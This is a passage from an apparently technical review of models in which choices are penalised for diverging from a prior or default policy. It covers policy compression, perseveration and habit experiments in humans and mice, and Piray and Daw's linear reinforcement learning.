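Evans and Prokopenko base their account of the boom mainly on the temperature T, which they found, under the previous prior, rose in the years up to 2015 and fell in 2016. They suggest that while prices were rising, people could rely on what they had done the year before and pay little attention to current conditions. When the market turned, the previous year's choices became a poor guide, so people had to look more closely at returns. Evans and Prokopenko propose that beliefs built up in this way may contribute to market collapses.

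The temperatures don't establish this account, though it is plausible. Converting from one prior to another changes μ but not T. If every search had found the best fit, and only one set of parameters gave that fit, the estimated temperatures would be identical under all five priors. A high T in 2015 would then show that choices responded weakly to differences in returns, but not whether people were falling back on last year's choices, an even split or a fixed preference for selling.

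A similar pattern appears without a prior based on past performance. Scharfenaker applied the original QRSE, which has a uniform prior, to monthly US share prices from 1926 to 2018. The estimated temperature tended to rise in the years before a recession and return to its trend afterwards. Scharfenaker suggests that heavier trading during a boom makes investors less attentive, an explanation that does not require them to carry earlier behaviour forward.

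Some of the movement may reflect the scale of returns. T and μ are in the same units as returns, so if the differences in growth between areas double while the distribution keeps its shape, the fitted temperature doubles too. A year in which some suburbs boomed and others stood still would have a high temperature even if people followed the market as closely as before. Dividing each year's T by that year's spread of returns would remove this effect.

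To separate the prior from the expectation, researchers need to measure one of them independently. Kuchler and colleagues similarly note that most observed choices are compatible with many combinations of preferences and expectations, so they recommend asking people directly what they expect. If Sydney residents had reported the growth they expected, μ could no longer be adjusted to offset the prior, and researchers could estimate the intercept from records of listings and purchases at different rates of growth. Kuchler and colleagues add that few data sets link people's housing expectations to their decisions.

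## Repeated responses in learning tasks: the prior as one's own average behaviour

People and animals tend to repeat their recent actions, whether or not those actions were rewarded. This is called perseveration. Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, trace the problem to two laws of learning proposed by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Under the law of effect, a reward makes the action that led to it more likely. Under the law of exercise, performing an action makes it more likely even if no reward follows. The law of exercise describes perseveration, but it is hard to see how this helps an agent that wants reward, since such an agent should choose actions based on the rewards they brought rather than how often it took them.

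In the Sydney housing model, the modellers assumed that agents would carry last year's choices forward. The psychologist Samuel Gershman and colleagues instead derive perseveration from the cost of deciding, in a theory they call *policy compression*. If departing from a prior policy has a cost and the agent can choose that prior, the best choice is the agent's own average behaviour.

### The cheapest prior

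Suppose that an agent faces situations s with frequencies P(s), takes action a in situation s with probability p(a|s), and has one prior q for all situations. Its average behaviour is p̄(a) = Σ P(s) p(a|s). The log-ratio that measures each departure from the prior splits in two:

log( p(a|s)/q(a) ) = log( p(a|s)/p̄(a) ) + log( p̄(a)/q(a) )

Now average both sides over situations and actions. The first term on the right becomes the policy complexity, which is the mutual information between situations and actions. The second term depends only on the action, so its average is the KL divergence of average behaviour from the prior:

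average KL from q = policy complexity + KL(p̄ from q)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p̄. So for any policy, the single prior that minimises the divergence is the agent's own average behaviour. The divergence that remains is the policy complexity, which arises because the agent's actions depend on the situation.

An agent that acts the same way in every situation therefore has zero divergence from a prior equal to its average behaviour. The agent in the running example faces only one situation, so it could move its prior to "always A" and take the better action every time without diverging from it. With an optimal prior, an agent makes systematic mistakes only because an action that is wrong in one situation is right in another.

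The best policy and the best prior depend on each other, because the choice formula is now

p(a|s) ∝ p̄(a) exp( U(s,a)/T )

and p̄ is itself an average of p. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes this as a fixed-point equation, with average behaviour on both sides. The standard way to solve it is the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, which Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, set out in two steps. Starting from a guess at the prior, compute the best policy for each situation. Then average that policy over the situations, use the result as the new prior, and repeat. The procedure converges on the best solution, provided that the first guess gives every action some probability.

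For example, an agent sees a circle on 75% of trials and a square on the rest. Action A pays 1 after a circle, action B pays 1 after a square, and mistakes pay nothing. At T = 0.5, starting from a uniform prior, the algorithm gives:

| Round | Prior on A | Probability of A after a circle | Probability of A after a square | Average probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
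| 2 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The agent is right 88% of the time both in the first round and in the limit, but its average divergence from the prior falls from 0.33 to 0.20. The divergence falls because the agent errs less often after a circle (3% of the time instead of 12%) and more often after a square (39% instead of 12%). An observer who looked only at the squares would see an agent that often repeats its usual action when that action is wrong. Above a temperature of about 0.91, the agent takes A on every trial, whatever the shape.

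### The same formula in economics

Economists reached this formula through rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. Matějka and McKay give the example of an employer who can interview candidates before hiring one. The theory measures the cost of interviewing by the mutual information between the candidates' true worth and what the employer learns. An efficient employer learns only whom to hire, because further detail would add to the cost without changing the decision. The cost of information then equals the mutual information between the candidates' worth and the hiring decision, which is policy complexity.

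The employer doesn't know which situation it is in, whereas a person in a learning task sees the image clearly but has trouble remembering or retrieving the right response. We can't tell these two difficulties apart from choices alone, because both lead to the same probabilities. The remedies still differ, since better information about the candidates would help the employer and more practice would help the learner.

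### Learners and players

Lai and Gershman (2024) point out in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* that the earliest tests of policy compression reused data from published experiments. Two such data sets bear on perseveration. In one, 91 people learned by trial and error which response was correct for each of three or six images. The other comes from 1,000 players of *Ebb and Flow*, an online task-switching game in which players reported either the direction leaves were moving or the direction the leaves were pointing. Most players had completed more than 2,000 trials.

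One can estimate the complexity of each person's policy from their choices, calculate the highest average reward possible at that complexity, and compare it with the reward the person earned. The two rewards correlated at 0.91 among the learners and 0.96 among the players. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each situation had a single correct response. People who answered correctly more often would generally have both a higher reward and a more complex policy, whatever produced their choices.

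People with low policy complexity also fell below the curve, earning less than they could have at the same complexity. They may lack the resources both to carry out a complex policy and to find the best simple one. Or they may be using a heuristic that needs little computation but does worse, instead of solving this problem.

The theory makes a sharper prediction about the weight on past behaviour. Write the choice formula as

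p(a|s) ∝ exp( U(s,a)/T + w log p̄(a) )

Earlier models of perseveration let the weight w take whatever value fitted best, but this model requires it to be 1. When w is free to vary, its best-fitting value lies between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the learners and 96% of the players, and a formal comparison strongly favours the model that fixes it at 1. That range is still fairly wide. If someone's average odds on an action are 4 to 1, a weight of 0.5 turns them into 2 to 1 and a weight of 1.5 turns them into 8 to 1.

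A bigger problem is that the fits measured average behaviour with a moving average over only five trials. The theory's average covers all the situations a person faces, and *Ebb and Flow* has 32, too many for five trials to sample. An average this short mostly records what the person has just done, so a simple tendency to repeat the last few key presses could pass for an optimal prior.

### Equally good responses

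Lai and Gershman designed three tasks to avoid this kind of difficulty. They recruited 200 people online, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. In the most direct test, one key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had a second correct key that was rewarded just as reliably. In the model, only the prior can favour one of two equally good keys, and a uniform prior favours neither. People preferred the key that was correct for all three images. They also earned more reward, with a less complex policy, than in a control condition with one correct key per image.

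In another task, each image had its own correct key, but one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer images, they were slightly more likely to press the key that was correct for the common image than the other wrong key, although both earned the same reward.

In the remaining task, the experimenters cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Two of the three images had the same correct key, and under the shorter limit people pressed that key more often for the third image, where it was wrong. Their other mistakes didn't increase noticeably. As in Ortega and Stocker's puzzle experiment, people with less time moved towards a favoured response rather than towards random choice, but here the experimenters had created the preference.

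Lai and Gershman compared policy compression with two models that learn about each image separately, neither of which reproduced the preference for the common key. But a learner who generalises from one image to another might reproduce it without any prior over actions. If a key has been rewarded for two images, it is a sensible first guess for a third, and a person who sometimes confuses the images will overrate it for the same reason. The bias would then lie in how much reward people expect from each key, that is, in U. Testing people on the same images long after they had learned the rewards would help to distinguish this explanation from a prior over actions.

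### Can a prior that never changes explain this?

In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) distinguish policy compression from models with a KL penalty. They write that the default distribution in those models is set in advance, typically uniform, and independent of the agent's policy. They argue that such a default can't account for perseveration that exploits regularities in the task.

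In their own experiment, seventy-five people saw one of six images and had to press one of seven keys within 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. Each image had one correct key, worth 1 point, and pressing another image's key lost 0.18. The seventh key was safe and earned 0.2 whatever the image. Someone who ignores the images should always press the safe key, since any other key earns only about 0.02 on average.

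With shorter deadlines, people used less complex policies and pressed the safe key more often. Its share of presses rose by more than 30 percentage points between the longest and the shortest deadline. A softmax agent with a uniform prior would not behave like this, because at these payoffs it presses the safe key at most about 15% of the time, however high its temperature. Liu and Gershman had also shown people the correct keys before they began, so a mistaken guess about the payoffs is a less likely explanation than in the earlier tasks. The theory doesn't describe everyone, though. Thirteen participants earned clearly less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time, and Liu and Gershman suspect they didn't understand well what each key paid.

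A fixed prior would fit these choices if it happened to favour the safe key, but that would be a strange coincidence. It can't explain the results of Lai and Gershman's tasks, because they varied at random which physical key was the useful one, so a preference that people brought with them would have cancelled out over 200 participants.

The objection therefore holds for a prior that never changes, but it is weaker against the KL model in general, which doesn't specify where the prior comes from. *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, for instance, models people judging how round an ellipse is, and limits how far they can depart from the choice strategy they had before seeing it. That strategy could change with experience. If the agent updates it until it matches its average behaviour, the KL model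 and policy compression give the same choices. An agent that repeatedly adopts its latest average behaviour as its prior, much as in the Sydney model, is in effect running the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

How quickly the prior changes is still in dispute. In Liu and Gershman's theory, the prior is optimal for the current task. If people instead learned it from their own behaviour, it would lag when the task changed, and for a while they would favour actions that no longer suited any common situation. An experimenter could look for this lag by making a rare image common halfway through a session. A prior that changes very slowly behaves like the habits described in the next section.

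### Repeating an answer for what it tells you

Economists studying habits have similarly asked whether people repeat an action because it worked or because repeating it saves effort. In *Habits as Adaptations*, Matysková, Rogers and colleagues (2019) showed 76 people grids of 100 red and blue dots, 51 of one colour and 49 of the other, and asked which colour was in the majority. Each problem had two rounds, each with a new grid. In some treatments, the majority colours of the two rounds were independent. In others, the majority colour stayed the same with probability 0.75 or 0.9, and participants knew this.

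Someone who is right 85% of the time in the first round, and who knows that the colour stays the same with probability 0.9, can repeat their first answer in the second round and be right 78% of the time without looking. Counting dots raises that figure but takes effort. A person who wants to save effort should therefore rely on the first answer, and more so when the colour is less likely to change and when less money is at stake.

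Matysková and colleagues estimated how much each element of the first round changed the chance of answering "red" in the second, allowing for the colour actually in the majority there:

| Persistence of colour | Prize for a correct answer | First colour revealed? | Effect of own first answer | Effect of first colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $10 | No | 19 points | None |
| 0.9 | $7 | No | 51 points | Not estimated |
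| 0.75 | $10 | Yes | None | 26 points |
| 0.9 | $7 | Yes | None | 50 points |

When the colours were independent, neither the first answer nor the first colour had a statistically detectable effect on the second answer. People repeated their first answer only when it carried information about the second round. Once the experimenters revealed the true first colour, participants followed that instead, and their own first answer had no detectable effect. This is hard to reconcile with the law of exercise, under which giving an answer should make it more likely to be given again, whether or not it is informative. The answer buttons also changed places at random, so participants weren't just repeating a movement.

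In KL terms, the prior here depends on a cue. The agent's average behaviour after answering "red", or after learning that the first colour was red, differs from its average behaviour overall. Matysková and colleagues describe the cost as a penalty on surprising choices, which makes the usual choice at each point more attractive.

The first round had a stronger effect when persistence was high and stakes were low. This difference was clear when people had only their own answer to go on (p = 0.009) and less clear when they knew the first colour (p = 0.06). But the experiment changed persistence and stakes together, so it doesn't show that lower stakes alone strengthen the effect. In the 0.9 treatment without feedback, the colour also happened to stay the same in every problem. This made it impossible to estimate the effect of the first colour there, or to establish that people were following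 their own answer in particular.

"Habit" also has a looser meaning in this experiment than usual. Matysková and colleagues count as habit any influence the first round has on second-round choices, other than through second-round payoffs. They didn't test whether people would keep repeating a choice after it stopped paying, which is the usual mark of a habit.

People also did not plan as well as the theory assumes. A first answer is worth more effort if it will be useful again in the second round, but participants were no more accurate in the first round when the colours were persistent and they expected no feedback. They used the information they had sensibly, but apparently did not foresee that they would need it.

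### What complexity costs

If policy complexity is a cost, people should use more complex policies when doing so brings more reward. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, tested this in four experiments with about 470 people, who again matched key presses to images. The experiments varied the wait between trials, the number of images and the size of the reward.

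Part of the cost is time. Liu and colleagues suppose that a person reads a stored code for the right response at a constant number of bits per second, so response time rises linearly with the length of the code, the same kind of rule that Wu and Sims used. Average response times fitted a straight line well. To earn the most reward per minute, a person should then respond quickly and roughly when the next trial starts at once, and more carefully when there is a two-second wait anyway. People did use more complex policies when the waits were longer, and also when there were more images to tell apart and when the rewards were larger.

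In all four experiments, however, people's policies were simpler than the ones that would have maximised their earnings, even after allowing for time. Liu and colleagues conclude that complexity has a mental cost of its own. They compared models with no such cost, a cost proportional to policy complexity I, and a cost with an added squared term, c₁I + c₂I². The model with the squared term predicted choices best every time.

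With a squared term, and leaving time aside, the temperature is the marginal cost, c₁ + 2c₂I, which rises as the policy becomes more complex. The choice formula still holds within any one task, but the same person will have a higher temperature in a task that calls for a more complex policy. Raising the stakes should therefore increase complexity by less than a constant temperature implies. This prediction falls between those of the constant temperature and the fixed cap, neither of which fitted the earlier evidence on stakes.

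The evidence from the stakes experiment is weaker than the rest. A correct response could earn 2.5 cents in the high-stakes condition. In the low-stakes condition it could earn 0.025 cents, and a wrong response earned 0.024. Participants in the low-stakes condition paid attention even though they had almost no financial reason to. To fit the model, Liu and colleagues assumed that these participants valued a correct answer at 75% of its value in the high-stakes condition, an assumption they call ad hoc. They had preregistered their predictions about behaviour, but not the comparison of cost functions.

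Garrido-Pérez and colleagues question whether policy complexity is the right quantity. A person who presses one key on every trial and a person who presses all the keys at random both have a policy complexity of zero, since neither responds to the situation. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues doubt that the two policies are equally easy to store. They also point out that people respond more slowly when they are less certain about which action to take, and that researchers who predict response times (Lai and Gershman among them) have to add this uncertainty to their equations separately.

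They therefore add a second cost, η times the average entropy of the agent's choices once it knows the situation, with η between 0 and 1. The solution becomes

p(a|s) ∝ exp( [ U(s,a)/T + log p̄(a) ] / (1 − η) )

so the weight on log average behaviour is no longer 1 but 1/(1 − η). If η is 0.2, the weight is 1.25. A fitted weight above 1 would then be evidence of a second cost, where the original theory has to treat it as an error, but a weight below 1 would still be unexplained. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues have not yet fitted the model to human choices. Doing so will be harder than before, because the extra term means that the alternating algorithm might settle on a solution that isn't the best.

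### Mice

The theory fits some animal experiments well. Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, reanalysed 55 sessions in which five mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right. The mice's reward was typically within about 3% of the best possible for their policy complexity. They leaned towards the side they chose more often in that session, and leaving average behaviour out of the formula made the fit considerably worse. Their dopamine response to a reward was also smaller after a choice that departed further from their average behaviour, which suggests how the brain might discourage complex policies as it learns.

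The mice that Lebedeva and colleagues studied did much worse. Ten mice turned a wheel left or right after a tone. One direction paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped every 125 to 175 trials, after a first block of variable length. An ideal observer of the rewards would have earned one on 77% of trials, but the mice managed 62%. After a swap, the ideal observer needed about two trials to get back to choosing correctly half the time, and the mice needed eleven. (These mice did not necessarily fall further short of what their limits allowed, because the ideal observer has no limit on complexity and the curve for Gershman and Lak's mice takes one into account.)

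Lebedeva and colleagues described each mouse's choices with a simple model:

log( p(right)/p(left) ) = P + R + b

Here b is a constant bias, P is a running average of the mouse's own choices, and R is a running average of the evidence from rewards about which side is better. Models without some form of perseveration fitted the mice worse. On average, the largest value that P could reach was more than three times the largest value of R.

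Lebedeva and colleagues simulated mice with weaker and stronger perseveration to test whether repetition helped. With all other settings matched to the real animals, reward was highest near the real mice's level of perseveration. But when the simulated mice gave more weight to rewards and averaged them over more trials, they earned more than the real ones, and perseveration no longer increased their reward. The real mice benefited from perseveration only because they learned poorly from reward.

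A mouse tends to choose the side that has been giving rewards, so the running average of its choices preserves evidence that its short and noisy memory for reward has lost. The participants in the dot-counting experiment used their first answers in much the same way until they had better information. Policy compression explains repetition by the cost of responding to the situation, but it is not obvious how to apply this to the mouse task. The tone was the same on every trial, so the mouse had no changing cue to ignore. One could treat the history of rewards as the situation, but Lebedeva and colleagues didn't estimate policy complexity in this sense.

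They did find signs that repeating is easier. The mice responded faster when they repeated a choice, and faster still after a long run of choices to one side, while the strength of the evidence from rewards had no detectable effect on their speed. When the researchers used light to silence part of the secondary motor cortex during a choice, the mouse was less likely to repeat its previous choice, took longer to respond and chose the better side less often. The choice made during silencing also had less influence on the next one, as if the mouse had partly failed to record it in its running average.

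## Overtrained routes and the Stroop task: habit as a slowly learned default

A running average over recent trials can explain why a mouse repeats its choices, but habits can take hundreds of repetitions to form, and they persist after they stop being rewarded. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) explains habits with a slowly changing prior policy, called the default policy. Piray and Daw also give an unusual reason for penalizing departures from it, which is that planning several steps ahead would be too hard without the penalty.

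### One map for many goals

In a maze, the best turn now depends on the turns the agent will take later. Suppose a rat can go left, to a junction between a box worth 3 and an empty box, or right, to a junction between two boxes worth 2 each. Left is worth 3 if the rat will choose well at the next junction but only 1.5 if it will turn at random there, while right is worth 2 either way. The rat therefore has to work out its second choice before its first, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

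One shortcut is the *successor representation*, a stored table of how often the agent will visit each state if it follows a given policy. Multiplying the table by the rewards gives the value of each state under that policy. But a table computed for random turns makes the rat turn right, and one computed for last week's choices can mislead it when the food moves.

Piray and Daw build on Todorov's discovery that a KL cost makes the value equation linear. Let v(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s onwards after deducting the cost of divergence, and let r(s) be the reward at s itself, which is negative if passing through s is costly. Each action leads to one known next state s′. The value of a single decision was T log Z, and the same result holds here with the value of the next state in place of U:

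v(s) = r(s) + T log Σ q(s′|s) exp( v(s′)/T )

Dividing by T and exponentiating gives

exp( v(s)/T ) = exp( r(s)/T ) Σ q(s′|s) exp( v(s′)/T )

The unknown quantities exp(v/T) now appear only in a weighted sum, so the agent can find them all at once with linear algebra. At a goal, where the journey ends, the value is just the goal's reward. For all the other states together, the solution is

exp(v/T) = M P exp(g/T), where M = ( diag(exp(−r/T)) − Q )⁻¹

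- *g* lists the rewards at the goals.
- *P* holds the probability that the prior policy leads from each state directly to each goal.
- *Q* holds the probabilities of moving between the other states under the prior policy.
- *M* is the stored map. Each entry adds up all the routes from one state to another, and gives more weight to routes that are cheap and that the prior policy makes likely.

Only g depends on what the agent currently wants, so the same map works for any set of rewards. A new wall does change the map, but Piray and Daw give a way to correct it with little computation, without starting again. In the rat's maze, with a uniform prior and no cost for walking, left is worth 2.36 at T = 1, and the rat goes left 59% of the time. At T = 0.5, left is worth 2.65, and the rat goes left 79% of the time.

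Real rats can replan in this way. Tolman and Gleitman let rats explore a maze with food in two end boxes, then shocked them in one box. On their next run the rats avoided the path to that box, though they had not walked it since the shock. Piray and Daw's simulated agent does the same once the entry for that box in g changes. A successor representation can also solve this problem, but it fails when a new reward changes the best choice at a later junction. People often solve problems of that second kind.

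This doesn't settle which map animals use. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compared three kinds of learning agent with real journeys through mazes, and the successor representation was the most likely model for 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The comparison did not include linear reinforcement learning.

### Why leaving the default has a cost

In most of the cases so far, the cost of divergence stood for effort, such as drawing more samples or storing a more complex policy. Piray and Daw instead use the cost to turn a planning problem that is too hard into a similar one that the agent can solve. Their agent seeks reward, and they don't assume that leaving the default uses energy or any other resource. The log of an average of exponentials replaces the maximum over later choices, and this approximation biases the agent towards the default as a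 side effect.

The approximation improves as T falls, but Piray and Daw argue that limited numerical precision prevents the brain from keeping T close to zero. The calculation multiplies very small probabilities by very large exponentials. At T = 0.01, a reward of 3 becomes exp(300), a number with 131 digits, and neurons can represent only a limited range of values. In one simulation, Piray and Daw had to set T to 10 to stop the exponential from overflowing.

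The approximation works well when T suits the rewards. The agent's average cost was close to the minimum in a seven-level decision tree with random costs at every state. In a 10 × 10 maze, the agent found the shortest path between every pair of locations.

The equation can fail badly when actions have uncertain results. Piray and Daw handle such tasks by first solving the problem as if the agent could choose the next state, then picking the actions that come closest to that solution. Suppose one option leads to a state where every action gives +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the other leads to a state with a slightly positive value. The second option is better because the gamble is worth 0 on average. But the equation treats the +10 as something the agent can steer towards. With a uniform prior and T = 1, this gives the gamble a value of 9.3, so the agent chooses it. Piray and Daw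 predict that people will either make the same mistake or take longer because they fall back on slower planning. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

### From repetition to habit

So far the default has been uniform. To produce habits, Piray and Daw let the agent's own choices change it. Each time the agent moves from one state to another, the default probability of that move rises by a fraction α of its distance from 1. The agent then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Rewards affect the default only through the choices they lead to.

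If an agent starts with even default odds on two options, choosing one of them n times raises the default odds on it to (1 + αn) to 1. If α is 0.01, the odds are 2 to 1 after 100 choices and 11 to 1 after 1,000. After those 1,000 choices, the other option must be better by T log 11, or about 2.4T, for the agent to choose it half the time. The required advantage, T log(1 + αn), grows more slowly as n increases, so the first hundred repetitions strengthen the habit more than the next hundred do.

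This rule moves the default towards the agent's average behaviour in each state, which is also the default that gives the lowest divergence if the agent keeps behaving the same way. A habit becomes a problem when the situation changes and the default is slow to adjust. Piray and Daw showed this by simulating an agent in a building with four rooms. They trained it for 1,000 episodes to find a goal in one room, with α set to 0.01, and then moved the goal. When the new goal was in the same room, the overtrained agent did better than an agent with a uniform default, because most of the old route was still useful. When the new goal was in a different room, the overtrained agent did worse and tended to enter the old room first.

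The published rule makes habits easier to lose than to acquire. After 1,000 choices of one option, 91 consecutive choices of the other bring the default back to even odds. In practice the agent would need more than 91 trials, because the habit makes it choose the new option less often at first.

A learned default also fits poorly with some of Piray and Daw's evidence from the brain. They suggest that *grid cells*, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, help to represent the stored map. In one experiment they cite, walls that formed a hairpin maze changed the cells' firing patterns, but training rats to run the same hairpin path in an open space did not. A successor representation should have changed with the rats' behaviour, and so should a default that copies the agent's choices, unless it changes too slowly to show up in such an experiment. Piray and Daw accept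 that long training could alter the map.

### Stroop errors and the pull of a cue

In the Stroop task, people read a colour word faster and more accurately than they name the colour of its ink, presumably because they have practised reading far more. Piray and Daw gave naming the ink a default probability of 0.2 and reading the word 0.8, the same prior as in the running example. Always naming the ink therefore diverges from the default about seven times as much as always reading the word, which would explain why overriding a practised response feels effortful.

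The behavioural data come from an earlier experiment by Krebs, Boehler and Woldorff, in which 20 people named ink colours. They made fewer errors on trials where a correct answer could earn money. The simulated agent shows the same pattern, since at T = 1 the choice formula gives 65% correct answers if a correct answer is worth 2, and 93% if it is worth 4. Piray and Daw chose the default and the reward by hand, so the simulation reproduces the direction of the effect but doesn't test its size.

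*Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* is a bias caused by a cue. A rat first learns that each of several cues comes before a particular food, whatever the rat does. Later, with no cues present, it learns which lever delivers which food. When the experimenter then presents a cue, the rat favours the lever for the matching food, even though the levers work the same way with or without the cue. Corbit, Janak and Balleine found this bias in an experiment with 16 rats, and it persisted after the rats had eaten their fill of both foods.

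In Piray and Daw's simulation, the first phase raises the default probability of the matching food from 1/3 to 1/2. All the foods are worth 5 when the simulated rat is hungry and 0 when it is sated. Since the foods are always worth the same as each other, their utilities cancel and the agent follows its default. The model therefore predicts a bias of the same size in hungry and sated rats. It doesn't predict how much a rat presses, because the agent can't choose not to press.

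According to a review by Eder and Dignath (2019), *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, cues keep their influence when a food loses a little of its value, for example because the animal has just eaten some, but lose much of it when the food becomes strongly undesirable. The choice formula can produce both results. Suppose a cue changes the default odds on a lever from even to 2 to 1:

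| Loss of value of the lever's food | Probability without cue | Probability with cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5T | 38% | 55% |
| 5T | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The cue adds 17 percentage points in the first two cases and almost nothing in the third. But if all the foods lose the same amount of value, the formula predicts the bias will persist however large the loss. An experiment that made every food strongly undesirable would test this.

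The Stroop and transfer results are evidence that leaving a default has a cost, but not for Piray and Daw's explanation of that cost. As they point out, these biases involve no planning, and simpler learning methods with the same cost would also produce them.

### A default that has to be simple

Piray and Daw set the default for the Stroop task by hand. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained an agent to learn one. They start from *dual-process theories*, which divide thought into a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one, and ask why a mind would have both. Their answer rests on the idea that the best model of past data is the one that gives the shortest description of them, counting both the model and the data's deviations from it. Here the data are the agent's own solutions to its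 tasks, and the model is its default policy. The agent maximises

expected reward − T × ( description length of q + KL divergence of p from q )

As in Moskovitz and colleagues' earlier simulation of choices based on a single attribute, one neural network produces the policy p and another produces the default q. Both receive the same inputs, but noise in the default network's connections penalises complexity, so that network learns to ignore inputs that do little to help it predict the first network's behaviour. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that a simple default helps the agent learn new tasks because it captures what the old ones had in common. In their simulations, agents trained this way learned related tasks faster than agents without the two penalties.

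In the Stroop simulation, the agent read words more often than it named colours during training. The default network learned to read the word and ignore both the ink and the instruction about which task to do. The divergence between the two networks was highest when the agent had to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour, and the agent was slowest on those trials. When it could choose between blocks of trials, it preferred blocks with fewer conflicts, as people do.

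Policy compression can't explain this bias if its prior is the same in every situation, because the habitual response depends on the word. A prior that favoured saying "red" would make the habitual response easier for the word "red" but harder for the word "blue". Moskovitz and colleagues' default can depend on the situation as long as the rule is simple, and "say the written word" is a simple rule.

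The model also reproduces the result of a standard laboratory test for habits. Experimenters reward an animal for pressing a lever, then start to deliver the reward whether or not it presses. Animals with little training soon press less, while those with long training keep pressing for longer. In the simulation, long training copies the pressing into the default, which then slows the policy's adjustment when the rewards change. Removing the default network weakens this effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, does in rats.

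Removing the other network instead leaves the agent with only its habits. After training in a maze with one frequent and one rare goal, it went to the frequent goal even when instructed to go to the rare one. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this to a patient with prefrontal cortex damage who often ended up at familiar places when trying to reach new ones.

Moskovitz and colleagues contrast their learned default with the fixed defaults of most earlier models that include a cost of control, but the default in Piray and Daw's four-room simulation is learned too. Their model differs from Piray and Daw's in its penalty on complexity, which determines what kinds of habit the agent can form. The evidence for this penalty is qualitative, because Moskovitz and colleagues compared patterns of behaviour and did not fit the model to individual people. In a two-stage gambling task, the agent divided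 neatly into a deliberate and a habitual part only under carefully chosen settings, and otherwise showed mixtures of the two. People and animals also show mixtures, but this task is a weak test of a model that can produce so many patterns.

*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar KL penalty in a simulated robot, but applies it to an internal "intention" that precedes the action. The robot's habits supply a prior over intentions and its goals supply a posterior. The robot averages the two, giving more weight to the less uncertain one, so a habit's influence depends on its reliability as well as on a fixed temperature.

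### Habits without reward

Many computational models treat habits as stored estimates of how much reward each action brings. In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig return to an older view, much like Thorndike's law of exercise, in which repetition alone forms habits. Piray and Daw acknowledge that their default is learned in much the same way.

In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation of how such a habit forms and fades. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the reward rates swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system, which learns from rewards, soon favours B. The habit system still favours A because the agent has been choosing it, and switches only after the agent has chosen B consistently for some time.

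The two theories differ in how habits and goals combine. In the KL model, a habit changes the intercept of the log-odds line but not its slope. In the theory of Miller and colleagues, the weight on the goal-directed system falls as the habit strengthens, so the line should also become flatter. An experimenter could test this by training people for different lengths of time and then varying the reward for breaking the habit.

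Recent experiments support the claim that habits form without reward. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent responses led to stronger habits, and the strength of these habits was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reached a similar conclusion from seven data sets with 594 participants. In most of the data sets, people learned which of three responses was correct for each of two to six images. Someone who learns gradually from rewards should avoid the wrong response they have tried most often. People did this when there were few images and they could remember their mistakes. With six images, participants in four of the five relevant data sets showed no sign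 of avoiding their more frequent mistake, and late in learning, participants in two data sets tended to repeat it.

The model that fit best combined a fast working memory with a slow process that counted how often the person had chosen each response to each image, whether or not the response was correct. On its own, the slow process would perform no better than chance. But because working memory often finds the right answer, the slow process mostly copies correct choices, and the combination looks like learning from reward. Collins also tried versions of the standard reward-learning model with policy compression, but they did not reproduce the pattern of errors. These results support Piray and Daw's account of how a default forms more than the KL cost, since Collins combines the two processes by averaging their policies.

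### Shortcuts in a virtual maze

A researcher who trains people on a route knows roughly what their default should be before testing them. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* (Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed an experiment of this kind by Boone and colleagues. Participants followed a marked route through a virtual maze five times, passing 12 landmarks. Then, on each of 40 trials, they started at one landmark and had to find another. One group could go any way they liked, and the other was told to take a shortcut.

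Lancia and colleagues set the default to the trained direction wherever the route passed, and to an even split among directions everywhere else. For each journey, they added up the divergence from this default along the path. They then calculated the shortest average path an ideal agent could achieve at each level of total divergence, and compared participants with this curve. They found:

- The shortcut group took shorter paths but diverged more from the default, by 0.52 units per step (p = 0.017).
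- About a third of participants in the free-choice group were very close to the ideal curve, against about a quarter in the shortcut group.
- In the free-choice group, people diverged more when the shortest path would save more distance (p = 0.01). In the shortcut group, the saving made no detectable difference (p = 0.49).

The last result fits the trade-off best. People who could choose their route left the trained one more readily when there was more to gain, while people told to find a shortcut had to leave it however much they stood to gain.

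Participants also stopped to look around more often at places where the choice of direction depended more on the goal (a correlation of 0.61). But a simple measure of how many shortest paths run through each place predicted their pauses equally well, so this result provides little evidence about the KL cost in particular.

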